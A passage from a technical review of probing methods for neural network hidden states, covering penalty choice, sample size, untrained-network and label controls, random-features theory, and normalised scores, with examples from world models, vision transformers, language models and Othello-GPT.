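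Even "a penalty of 1" is ambiguous, because some software sums the errors over all samples and some averages them. Averaging makes the same penalty n times as strong, where n is the number of samples. In the first row of the table, this would reduce the R² from 0.9999 to 0.75. Jiang made the penalty n times as strong in a logistic regression with 11 classes and 64,000 training examples, and the accuracy at one layer fell from 0.978 to 0.418.

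Logistic regression can also stop too early if the optimiser reaches its iteration limit before it converges. Jiang allows up to 10,000 iterations, records how many each fit used, and marks a result as failed if the probe at any layer did not converge.

### Width and sample size

Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so its predictions do not depend on the scale of the features. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use it for their linear probes. The drawback is that an unpenalised probe needs many more examples than the hidden state has coordinates. For labels that have nothing to do with the hidden states, a probe with p coordinates and n independent training examples has an R² of about p/n on its own training set. On held-out data, the R² is about

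−p / (n − p − 1)

The three models in the study have hidden states of very different widths. The table shows the formula's result for each one, so all the scores are for meaningless labels.

| Training examples | LeWorldModel (192) | TD-MPC2 (512) | DreamerV3 (1,536) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −0.11 | −0.34 | −3.3 |
| 10,000 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| 80,000 | −0.002 | −0.006 | −0.02 |

With 2,000 examples, the wider models would look much worse than the narrowest one even though none of them contains the variable. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained on 800 of 1,000 episodes with 100 steps each, or 80,000 examples. Successive steps are similar, so the number of independent examples is somewhere between 800 and 80,000.

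Held-out R² scores far below zero usually come from too few examples or too weak a penalty. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, fitted ridge probes with a fixed penalty of 1 to two models of Atari games, using 10,000 frames per game. For the horizontal position of the ball in Breakout, the R² was −0.51 with shuffled labels, −1.21 for a random network and −1.31 for the raw pixels. A probe with all its weights at zero would have scored about 0, so these negative scores reflect a bad fit. They do not show that the pixels lack the ball's position, which is visible in the frames.

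The number of examples needed depends on the size of the difference the researcher wants to detect. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) proposes starting with a small pilot study of the two setups to be compared. The researcher then uses a theoretical bound on the probe's generalisation error to find how many training examples would keep that error below half the difference between the two setups' scores. With training, validation and test sets in the ratio 8:1:1, the total is 1.25 times this number. If the pilot finds almost no difference between the setups, there may be no real difference to detect.

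### Comparing with a small nonlinear probe

A failed linear probe does not show that a variable is absent from the hidden states, so researchers often fit a small MLP to the same states and compare the two probes' scores on the same test set.

If the gap between the linear probe and the MLP probe is small, the linear probe missed little. On Singh's 4,000 frames, the R² for position was 0.9977 with a linear probe and 0.9994 with an MLP. Jiang found gaps of at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers where parity or the nesting depth of brackets became readable. In the first layer of the Mamba network trained on brackets, the gap was about 6 points, but one layer later it had almost disappeared. Apparently the first layer held the depth in a partly nonlinear form, which the next layer made linearly readable.

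A linear probe can do much worse than an MLP even when no information has been lost. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider took the five numbers that describe the state of CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. They passed these through three fixed 5 × 5 linear maps, with a leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero) after each of the first two. Every step is reversible, so the output determines the state completely. An MLP recovered the state with an R² of 1, but a linear probe did poorly.

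The gap between the linear probe and the MLP is harder to interpret if the linear probe has failed. In one of the later layers of DIAMOND, a model that generates game frames by removing noise from them, Zhang reports an R² of −0.27 for the ball's position in Breakout with a linear probe and 0.91 with an MLP. Zhang concludes that the layer encodes the position nonlinearly. This may be partly right, but a nonlinear code alone would lower a well-fitted linear probe's R² only to about 0. The penalty was probably too weak for this layer, or the test frames differed from the training frames. A stronger penalty might close some of the gap. In Pong, a linear probe on the same layer reached an R² of 0.95.

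An MLP can also make the gap too large by doing some of the computation itself, so it needs the same controls as a linear probe. It occasionally does worse than the linear probe because it is harder to train. For the paddle's position in IRIS, the other model in Zhang's study, the MLP scored 0.9987 and the linear probe 0.9994. The gap is therefore only an estimate of how nonlinear the code is, and a difference of a few thousandths in either direction means little.

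### Scoring and choosing a layer

The score should suit the variable. For angles, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fit separate probes to the sine and the cosine, combine the two predictions into an angle, and measure the error the short way around the circle. They report errors in degrees, centimetres, or metres per second. These are easier to judge than an R² and do not depend on how much the variable varies in the test set.

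When a probe predicts classes, overall accuracy can hide failure on rare ones. Jiang had language models count the open brackets in Python code, and only 7 of the 16 possible counts occurred in a sample of 2,000 excerpts. Overall accuracy differed by as much as 0.55 from balanced accuracy, which gives every class the same weight.

Researchers usually probe every layer and report the best one. They should choose it on validation data, because the highest of 24 noisy test scores will tend to be too high. When probes on several layers are close to perfect, the choice is also arbitrary. On the bracket-depth task, probes reached an accuracy of 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers of every architecture Jiang trained. In the four-layer Mamba, the "best" layer was the third or the fourth, depending on the random seed.

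The probe scored the same at the third and fourth layers, but removing its direction from the hidden state reduced the network's above-chance accuracy by 12 to 14% at the third layer and not at all at the fourth. When results were averaged over seeds, this difference looked like variation between networks, although it came only from how the software broke ties between layers. Jiang now takes the earliest layer that scores within half a percentage point of the maximum.

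## Comparing with untrained networks of the same architecture

Once a probe fits well, the next step is to fit it again on an untrained control, a network of the same architecture with random weights. If both networks give the same score, the score is no evidence that the network learned anything about the variable during training. The control is easy to run because it needs only the code that builds the network. Probes on untrained networks often score high.

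### How random weights make a variable readable

A ReLU neuron with a single input x computes something like max(0, x − t), which is flat below the threshold t and rises above it. A probe can fit any line that bends at the neurons' thresholds by adding up their outputs with suitable weights. Random weights put the thresholds in random places, but a wide layer has thresholds almost everywhere, so the probe can fit nearly any smooth curve.

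For example, let x be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the variable be x². A probe on x alone fails, because x² is high at both ends of the range. A few neurons change that:

| What the probe can use | R² for x² |
|---|---|
| x alone | 0 |
| x and one neuron with its threshold at 0.5 | 0.70 |
| x and one neuron with its threshold at 0 | 0.94 |
| x and three neurons with thresholds at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 | 0.996 |

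Nobody trained these neurons to compute x². If their thresholds are random, the probe needs more neurons, because some thresholds fall where they don't help. With many inputs, each neuron's output bends along a random direction, and the probe needs still more neurons. The same principle applies as long as the variable is a reasonably smooth function of the input.

### The random-features result

*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) turned this effect into a practical method for speeding up kernel machines. A kernel machine compares a new input with stored training examples, using a kernel k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. Its prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities. Kernel machines can approximate any function given enough data, but they become very slow on large datasets.

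Rahimi and Recht replaced the comparisons with random features such as

z(x) = √2 · cos(ω·x + b)

where ω is a random vector and b a random shift between 0 and 2π. If ω comes from the right distribution, which depends on the kernel, the product z(x)·z(x′) equals k(x, x′) on average. Averaging over D features therefore approximates the kernel, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√D. A linear regression on the features can then do the work of the kernel machine. A linear probe on a random layer is the same arrangement.

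The approximation can still be poor at a realistic width. On a forest-cover dataset, 5,000 random cosines gave an error rate of 11.6%, against 2.2% for an exact kernel machine, though on a dataset of 32,000 census records, 500 cosines gave 14.9% against 15.1%. Rahimi and Recht found that random cosines suit tasks that require smooth interpolation and do worse when a task requires memorising many local details.

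Kutluozen and colleagues restate the result for probes. Suppose that there are k latent variables, that no random feature exceeds K in size, and that a kernel machine could represent each variable with a norm of at most B, where the norm measures how complicated the function is from the kernel's point of view. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, some linear probe has a total squared error of at most ε once the number of features reaches

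d = k·K²·B² / (ε·δ)

For one variable with a variance of 1, an error of 0.1 corresponds to an R² of 0.9. With K² = 2, as for the cosines above, and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 1,000 features when B² = 5 and 10,000 when B² = 50. The bound is loose, so fewer features will usually do, but it shows that the number needed depends heavily on B.

B should be modest for the position of a large object in an image, which changes smoothly with the pixels, but it is probably enormous for the colour of a disc in Othello, which can depend on a long chain of flips. The formula guarantees only that good weights exist, and a probe with few training examples may not find them. So the argument is a serious objection to high scores for simple, smooth variables and a weaker one for variables that take many steps to compute. For instance, Karvonen's untrained chess network scored far below the trained one.

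Training also matters in language models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three of them for small groups of coordinates that respond to related words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and untrained copies scored 0.60 to 0.68. The paper attributes the untrained copies' above-chance scores to similarities between the input vectors, which remain after the vectors pass through random weights.

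### Trained and untrained vision models

The random ReLU network in Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation needed a width of only about 100, which fits the random-features result. But its input was 256 fixed random cosines of the two latent variables, not the variables themselves. These cosines are already random features, so a linear probe could probably have read the variables directly from the input. The simulation may therefore be better evidence that a random network keeps variables readable than that it makes them readable.

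Their tests on images are more informative. They drew 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, each with four people and two animals, and probed for the 12 coordinates of their positions. The main model was DINOv3-B, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images. With a fixed ridge penalty, the average R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained one. With a cross-validated penalty, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66. The apparent effect of training fell from 0.55 to 0.25 because the untrained hidden states had 14 to 29 times less variance, and the fixed penalty had constrained their probe too much.

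The table shows cross-validated scores for all the models compared. DINOv2 also learns from unlabelled images, DeiT from labelled images and CLIP from captioned images. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels step by step instead of using attention.

| Model | Coordinates | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 384 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| DINOv3-B | 768 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
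| DINOv3-L | 1,024 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DINOv2-B | 768 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| DeiT-B | 768 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| CLIP-B | 768 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Within the DINOv3 family, the untrained score rises with width, while the trained score barely changes. Other factors also affect the untrained score, since the four models with 768 coordinates range from 0.45 to 0.66 before training. The untrained ResNet-50 did slightly better than the trained one. Kutluozen and colleagues leave this model out of their counts because its normalisation layers use averages collected during training, which an untrained network does not have.

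The scores behind the average also differ widely between variables. With the fixed penalty, the untrained DINOv3-B scored 0.41 on the people's positions but only 0.17 on those of the smaller animals, which were still harder to read after cross-validation. In a simpler set of images, each with one smiley face, the untrained network matched the trained one on the face's position, size and skin colour, with an R² above 0.85. On the shape of the eyes and mouth and on eye colour, it never exceeded 0.23, while the trained network reached 0.67 to 0.99. The architecture alone seems to make variables almost fully readable when they affect many pixels, but not when they affect only a few.

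Random layers can also make a variable harder to read. A linear probe on the pixels of the drawn scenes, shrunk to 32 × 32, had an R² of 0.995, higher than a probe on any network in the table. *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for linear probes that sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. Accuracy was 39.0% on the raw pixels and 35.5% on an untrained ResNet18. The untrained control therefore cannot replace a probe on the input, because a probe on a trained network can beat one on its untrained copy and still score lower than a probe on the input.

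### Two cases where training added little

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed SynFlowNet, a model that designs molecules by choosing chemical reactions one after another. Its training rewards high drug-likeness scores. They ran 32,054 molecules through the network, stored a 256-coordinate hidden state for each, and fitted linear probes for 11 chemical properties. Many of the probes scored high, including an R² of 0.996 for molecular size.

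They then built the same network with random weights and repeated the procedure. The R² for drug-likeness was 0.586 with the trained network and 0.581 with the untrained one. Training raised R² most for flexibility, by 0.036, and the untrained network was marginally better on size and weight. All these properties are functions of the molecule's structure, which the network receives as its input.

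Training had changed the network, since only the trained version can generate good molecules, but the probes could not detect what it had learned. Equal scores are therefore not evidence that a network learned nothing. A S and colleagues also point out that they used only one random network, varying the data splits but not the random weights. Using a single random network hardly matters for a difference of 0.005, but it leaves the smaller differences between properties uncertain.

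Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026) compared two encoder architectures in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*. Their data came from time projection chambers, gas-filled detectors that record the tracks of charged particles as clouds of points, each with a position and a charge. One encoder was a ResNet, which mixes neighbouring points through convolutions. The other was a PointNet-style encoder, which applies the same small network to every point separately. Both end by taking the maximum over all points and produce 512 coordinates.

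Each encoder was trained on an easy two-way classification and then frozen, and linear classifiers were fitted for other tasks. The magnesium tasks are to distinguish three kinds of decay, and the oxygen and boron tasks are to sort events by number of tracks. The table shows average accuracy over five runs for encoders trained on data from the same detector.

| Task | Always guessing the commonest class | ResNet, random | ResNet, trained | PointNet, random | PointNet, trained |
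|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium-20 | 54.3% | 91.1% | 97.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Magnesium-21 | 56.3% | 85.2% | 95.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Oxygen-16 | 48.2% | 60.1% | 70.1% | 80.1% | 83.5% |
| Boron-10 | 51.7% | 52.1% | 62.7% | 87.2% | 89.9% |

The random PointNet beats the trained ResNet on every task. PointNet improved less with training than the ResNet did, but comparing only the trained encoders could suggest that it had learned more about particle tracks. The random PointNet may do well because the maximum of a random function over all points reflects how far a track extends in some direction. Physicists assigned the magnesium labels by range and energy, so track length is very close to what the probe had to predict for magnesium.

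Wheeler and colleagues summarise their results with macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over classes. In all 16 combinations of architecture, task and training data that they tested with a linear probe, the gain from always guessing the most common class to probing a random encoder was larger than the gain from the random encoder to the trained one.

That count somewhat overstates the role of architecture. On boron, the untrained ResNet is barely more accurate than a classifier that always gives the same answer, but its macro-F1 is 0.51 against 0.34, because the constant classifier scores zero on the class it never predicts. Measured by accuracy, training added more than architecture in both ResNet settings for boron, which makes the count 14 out of 16. The 16 settings also share only eight untrained scores. For PointNet, though, architecture added more than training on every task by either measure.

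### Earlier evidence from language

Language researchers had met the same problem years before. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) probed LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word. The probes were small MLPs rather than linear classifiers. They had to predict each word's part of speech and its supertag, a much finer grammatical label with 1,327 possible values. The table gives results for the best layer of each kind of network.

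| Probe's training data | Label | Commonest label for each word | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Part of speech | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| All | Supertag | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| 1% | Part of speech | 81.8% | 79.5% | 94.8% |
| 1% | Supertag | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, when the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network was only about 3 points behind the trained one in one comparison and 8 in the other. With 1% of the data, the untrained network did worse than a simple lookup table, while the trained network's score dropped far less. Zhang and Bowman suspected that an untrained LSTM preserves information about neighbouring words, and that a probe with many examples can memorise which combinations of those words go with which label. To test this, they probed for the neighbouring words themselves, and the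 untrained networks beat all the trained ones. Repeating the comparison with less probe data can therefore reveal a benefit of training that is hard to see with a large dataset.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, asked how much training adds to sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. They fed pretrained word vectors through random networks and fitted logistic regressions on the outputs for ten tasks. On average, the best random encoder scored 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. The comparison with SkipThought is not quite fair, because SkipThought used older word vectors. The random encoders also relied on some learning, since their word vectors had been trained on large amounts of text.

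The random encoders did worst where word order mattered. In detecting whether two adjacent words had been swapped, a random LSTM reached 55.2% accuracy and SkipThought 69.4%, with chance at 50%. This fits the random-features argument, because the input directly provides single words but not their arrangement.

### Separating architecture from training

To separate the two influences, a researcher needs at least two architectures, each trained and untrained, with several random seeds for every combination. The following invented numbers are R² values for the same variable, averaged over seeds.

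| | Architecture A | Architecture B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.80 | B ahead by 0.20 |
| Trained | 0.90 | 0.92 | B ahead by 0.02 |
| Gain from training | 0.30 | 0.12 | A ahead by 0.18 |
| Share of the remaining gap closed | 0.75 | 0.60 | A ahead by 0.15 |

The share in the last row is the gain divided by the distance between the untrained score and 1. For A it is 0.30/0.40, and for B it is 0.12/0.20.

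For reading the variable from a trained network, B is only 0.02 better. The difference of 0.20 before training shows how much more B's architecture provides without any learning. The gains of 0.30 and 0.12 show how much additional variance became linearly readable through training. But B could not have gained 0.30, because it started only 0.20 below the maximum. The shares of 0.75 and 0.60 account for this by measuring how much of the variance that was unreadable before training became readable in each network.

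The gain in accuracy and the share of errors removed can lead to different conclusions on real data. On boron, training raised the ResNet's accuracy by 10.6 points and PointNet's by 2.6, but it removed about a fifth of each untrained network's errors.

The shares depend on the assumption that a perfect score is possible. If noise in the variable limited every probe to an R² of 0.925, A would have closed 92% of the gap (0.30 of 0.325) and B 96% (0.12 of 0.125), which would put B ahead. Shares also become unstable when an untrained network scores close to the maximum, as PointNet does on the magnesium tasks, because a small change in the score then causes a large change in the share.

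Comparing scores across several random seeds shows which differences are larger than chance would explain. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03 and each combination has five seeds. Each average then has a standard error of about 0.013. The difference of 0.02 between the trained networks has a standard error of 0.019, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference of 0.18 between the gains combines four averages and has a standard error of 0.027, so it is almost certainly real.

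The number of seeds needed depends on the architecture. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which compares vision models with brain recordings, found that results for untrained networks varied more between seeds for two convolutional designs than for a vision transformer. In all three, this variation was generally smaller than the gap between trained and untrained networks. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared each image's ten nearest neighbours in the space of hidden states. Two untrained vision models of the same architecture shared 83% of these neighbours on average, while a trained and an untrained model shared only 19%. This suggests that much of an untrained network's geometry comes from its architecture rather than from the random draw of its weights.

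A researcher can also pair each trained network with its own starting weights and compute the gain for each seed. This removes some noise if networks that start with a high score also tend to finish with one. The benefit is probably small, because *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that biases in a transformer's starting weights were still detectable after training, but only as a weak correlation.

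### What has to match

The trained network and its control automatically have the same architecture. A comparison between architectures needs more care, and four properties matter most.

In an untrained network, a wider hidden state gives the probe more random features and more weights to fit. Wieting and Kiela averaged 300-coordinate word vectors and identified the type of a question with 81.5% accuracy. Randomly projecting the same vectors to 4,096 coordinates raised this to 88.8%. They recommend comparing encoders only at equal width and with the same classifier. If the widths differ, the researcher can reduce the wider state to the size of the narrower one, for example with a random projection, and report the scores before and after.

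The networks should also have similar numbers of parameters, but it is often impossible to match both parameter count and width. Wheeler and colleagues matched the width at 512, but their ResNet had 21.4 million parameters and their PointNet had 84,000. The smaller network did better, so size is not a simple explanation for their result. But the two designs differ in so many ways that we cannot tell from the experiment which difference made PointNet's random features so useful.

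Researchers usually can't match two architectures on both training steps and task loss. After the same number of steps, one may have learned its task less well, and a lower probe score may reflect only that. If training stops at the same loss, one may have trained for much longer. The best solution is to save checkpoints throughout training and plot the probe's score against the loss. If the curves for two architectures coincide, the networks differ in how fast they learn but not in how readable the variable is at a given loss.

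A fair comparison requires choosing the penalty separately for each network, as the DINOv3 scores show, and choosing the layer separately too. Untrained networks often do best near the input. In Othello-GPT with random weights, accuracy fell slightly from layer to layer, and in Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs the first layer scored higher than the second. Probing the untrained network only at the trained network's best layer can therefore overstate the effect of training.

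### Whether random weights are a neutral baseline

A network with random weights still has structure. Its weights come from a distribution that is usually chosen to make training go well, and a different distribution could give a different baseline.

Transformers can be very sensitive to how they are initialized. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) analyses how hidden states change with depth before training. If attention starts out spread evenly over all positions, the states at different positions can become identical, which the paper calls rank collapse. If attention starts out too concentrated, it fixes on arbitrary positions. The outcome depends on the scale of the weights that control attention and on the strength of the residual connections. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) found that the similarity between positions in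 random transformers rose with depth. A probe on a collapsed network would fail to read anything that differs between positions, so the comparison would make all of that information appear to come from training.

The effective dimension of the hidden states varies too. One measure is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ are the variances along the hidden states' principal directions. If the variance is spread equally over n directions, the ratio is n. For celebrity photographs, Kutluozen and colleagues report 48.2 for the trained DINOv3-B and 2.5 for its untrained version, although both have 768 coordinates. For simple images of single shapes, the untrained DINOv3-B had a ratio of 1.9 and the untrained CLIP 18.7.

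A probe can score well even when the ratio is low. On another set of simple images, the two untrained models had ratios of 3.8 and 2.3, but linear probes still reached an R² of about 0.96, matching the trained models. A probe can read the variable from directions with little variance if the penalty is weak enough. Scale and effective dimension mainly affect how much data a probe needs and how strongly a penalty distorts its score.

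The best default is to use the trained network's own starting weights, since the question is usually what training added to that network. These weights are also unlikely to be in a collapsed state, because networks that start in one generally fail to train. If the untrained score is important to the argument, the researcher can repeat the control with larger and smaller starting weights. Another option is to shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their scale but destroys their arrangement.

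Even with a good control, a gain in probe accuracy from training does not show that the network needed the variable for its task. Sarnthein and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the outputs of an untrained network on CIFAR-10 images. They used no labels, so the task did not involve the ten image categories. Yet the accuracy of linear probes for those categories rose from 35.5% to 46.0% for a ResNet18 and from 36.6% to 52.0% for a VGG11, another convolutional network. Both ended up above the 39.0% for raw pixels. The improvement was much smaller when the training images were random noise, so it depended on the structure of real images.

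## Controls on labels, inputs and training data

A control with an untrained network shows how much of a probe's score comes from the architecture. Researchers change the labels, the inputs or the training data to test what this control cannot: whether the probe memorised its labels, whether simple features of the input already predict the variable, and whether the network learned the variable because its task required it.

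### Random labels

A probe can predict a word's part of speech without reading any grammar from the hidden state. If the hidden state identifies the word, the probe can learn from its training examples that "the" is an article and "of" a preposition. Zhang and Bowman's lookup table worked this way and was right for 89.9% of words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far a probe can get by memorising. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real labels and with similar frequencies. A word keeps its random label in every sentence, so "run" might count as a preposition throughout. The only way to predict such a label is to recognise the word and remember what label it had. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define

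selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. The table shows results for its first layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weights of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

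All four probes score about equally well on part-of-speech tagging. But the large MLP also learned 92.8% of the arbitrary labels in the control task, so its tagging score is much weaker evidence that ELMo encodes grammar. Reducing the MLP to 10 neurons lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12 points on the control task. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrict a probe, slightly lowered the MLP's selectivity. Linear probes memorise too, and the one tested here learned 71.2% of the arbitrary labels.

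A control task can also reveal a difference that an untrained control misses. A linear probe scored almost the same on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors (96.3%) as on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but the control-task scores were 75.7% and 65.2% respectively. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied heavily on recognising words. Words were harder to recognise in ELMo's second layer, so the probe on that layer must have used something else to reach similar accuracy.

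*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the word determines its random label, so a hidden state that identifies the word already contains what the control task requires. The paper's method scored 94.3% on parts of speech and 74.5% on the control task. Those scores would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection matters when comparing architectures because a residual stream tends to preserve the input word, while a design that overwrites its hidden state at every layer may not. The second design could then have higher selectivity without encoding any more grammar.

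Selectivity also depends on the probe's settings (see the table). *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A memorised list takes more bits to send than a simple rule, so the researcher does not have to tune the probe for selectivity first.

### Labels that follow position

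The simplest control for other variables is to shuffle the labels among all the examples. *Inside the Loop* (2026) did this for transformers that reuse their layers several times to follow links through a permutation of 16 items. Probes with shuffled labels reached at most 0.19 accuracy. This is three times chance (1/16) and too high to be explained by sampling noise on 5,000 test rows, so the shuffled score is a safer reference than theoretical chance. Probes on an untrained network stayed within 0.008 of chance, as expected for a variable that takes several steps to compute.

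Shuffling all the labels removes every regularity from them, so the control is easy to beat. In Othello, a probe that read only the move number would beat it, because the board fills up during the game. A more demanding control keeps the regularity the probe might exploit and removes the rest.

As a control, Jiang gave each string the whole label sequence of another string, which kept the usual distribution of labels at each position. Guessing the most common label at each position is right 50% of the time for parity, 24.2% for bracket depth and 17.7% for a task with permutations of three items. Probes trained on the swapped labels averaged within 0.3 points of these figures at every layer. Probes trained on the real labels were right almost every time on the first two tasks and at least 93.8% of the time on the third. Neither position nor the capacity of the probe can explain those higher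 scores.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for probes that predict which hidden states will succeed when researchers patch them into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by reading a state's position. The first control gives all states at a position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can recover position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so only a probe that separates success from failure within a position can beat it. All 50 main probes beat the second control. Their AUROC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

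Some comparisons listed as controls do not measure chance performance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares its probes with probes on shuffled labels, on short character sequences from the input text, and on hidden states randomly projected to 64 coordinates. The projected states still contain part of the original information, so a high score on them is not evidence against the probe. It shows that the variable survives compression. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider train a control probe to predict shuffled targets from the true state of the environment, and use its error as the 100% mark for every model. This puts the models on a common scale, but it cannot test whether a probe could memorise targets from the hidden states, because the control probe never receives them.

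### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Even a highly selective probe may have read something that was obvious from the input. Garg proposes comparing each score with two reference points. Let T be the variable, I the full input to the network, and O a simple part or summary of that input. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

where E[Var(T | O)] is the variance that remains in T, on average, once O is known. The floor is therefore the best R² that any predictor could reach from O, and the ceiling the best that any could reach from I. The headroom is the difference between them, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

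U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The same R² can give very different normalised scores:

| | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom | Probe's R² | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Case 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

In the first case, simple inputs account for most of the score, and the probe recovers a third of what the rest of the input could add. In the second case, the probe recovers five sixths of that. If a probe scores below the floor, its score is no evidence that the hidden state contains anything beyond O.

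In the pendulum example, let O be the latest angle and I the whole series of angles. If every recorded swing has the same energy, the angle alone determines the speed. The floor for speed is then 1, which leaves no headroom, so no probe score can show that the network compares successive angles. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. The floor for velocity is still 0, because the angle does not determine the direction of the swing. But if the angle readings are very noisy, velocity is hard to estimate even from the whole series, so the ceiling falls towards the floor. Garg calls this weak identification.

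Garg also derives a bound on the headroom for each case. Let Z be the hidden part of the world on which T depends, and X the evidence in I beyond O. Then

headroom ≤ E[L² · Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

headroom ≤ M² · MI(X; Z | O) / (2 · Var(T))

L is the fastest rate at which T can change with Z, M is the most that T can change, and MI is the information that X provides about Z once O is known. Headroom vanishes if T barely changes with Z or if X provides almost no information about Z beyond O.

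### A drop in the score without a loss in the hidden state

Garg tested the method on small transformers that combine the results of 32 simulated studies of the same effect. For each study, the transformer receives an estimate and its sampling variance, σ². The true effects also vary between studies with variance τ², which the transformer does not receive. The best weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²), so the transformer has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter.

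The main variable was the logarithm of the total weight, and O was the list of sampling variances. Garg then changed the data so that sampling variance made up 71% of the total variance, compared with typically 31% during training. The floors and ceilings in the table are exact because the process behind the data is known. The scores come from the best of several linear and nonlinear probes on the largest transformer, which has 794,000 parameters.

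| Variable | Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe's R² | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log total weight | As in training | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Log total weight | Shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| τ² | As in training | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| τ² | Shifted | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

The shifted data contain less information about τ². Raw scores for both variables fell sharply, but the ceilings fell by about as much, and the share of headroom recovered did not fall. The lower raw scores therefore do not show that the hidden state lost information about either variable.

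This result concerns only the hidden state. The transformer's predictions did get worse, with squared error rising 12-fold, compared with about sixfold for a reference predictor that knows τ². The transformer's error therefore rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times the reference error. Some of that gap is unavoidable because the transformer has to estimate τ², but part of it may come from poor use of information that the hidden state still contained.

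The normalised score, U, also depends on how the researcher estimates the ceiling. When Garg used linear predictors throughout, the ceiling for the log total weight on the original data fell from 0.82 to 0.63, and U rose from 0.78 to 0.95. The U of 0.78 compares the probe with the best possible predictor, and the U of 0.95 compares it with the best linear predictor from a fixed list of features. Researchers who report U should therefore state which kind of ceiling they used.

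A probe's floor is itself an estimate, so beating it by a few points may not show anything. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used probes to test whether language models had seen benchmark questions during training, and subtracted a baseline for differences in wording between the sets of questions. This correction varied across random splits 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the score varied under random labels. Accounting for this variation raised the study's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

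### Othello against three floors

For Othello-GPT, Garg estimated floors from three increasingly detailed summaries of the moves, none of which simulates flips. Predicting from the square and move number alone gives an accuracy of 0.62. Adding information about the last four moves raises it to 0.66, and adding who placed each disc and how long ago raises it to about 0.80. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. The table uses the highest floor.

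| Labels | Probe | Floor | Accuracy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white | Linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black/white | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine/yours | Linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe scores below the floor, while the linear mine/yours probe recovers 92% of the headroom above it. Recovering any of that headroom requires information about flips.

The score of −0.30 makes the black/white probe look worse than it is, because the floor comes from boosted decision trees, a nonlinear method. When the floor also comes from a linear predictor, it is 0.76 and U is −0.07. Garg also used conditional probing, which here meant fitting linear probes to the placement features and the hidden state together. Adding the hidden state to the placement features changed accuracy by −0.001 for black/white and by 0.180 for mine/yours. This leads to the same conclusion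 without relying on the nonlinear floor.

### Places, truth and users

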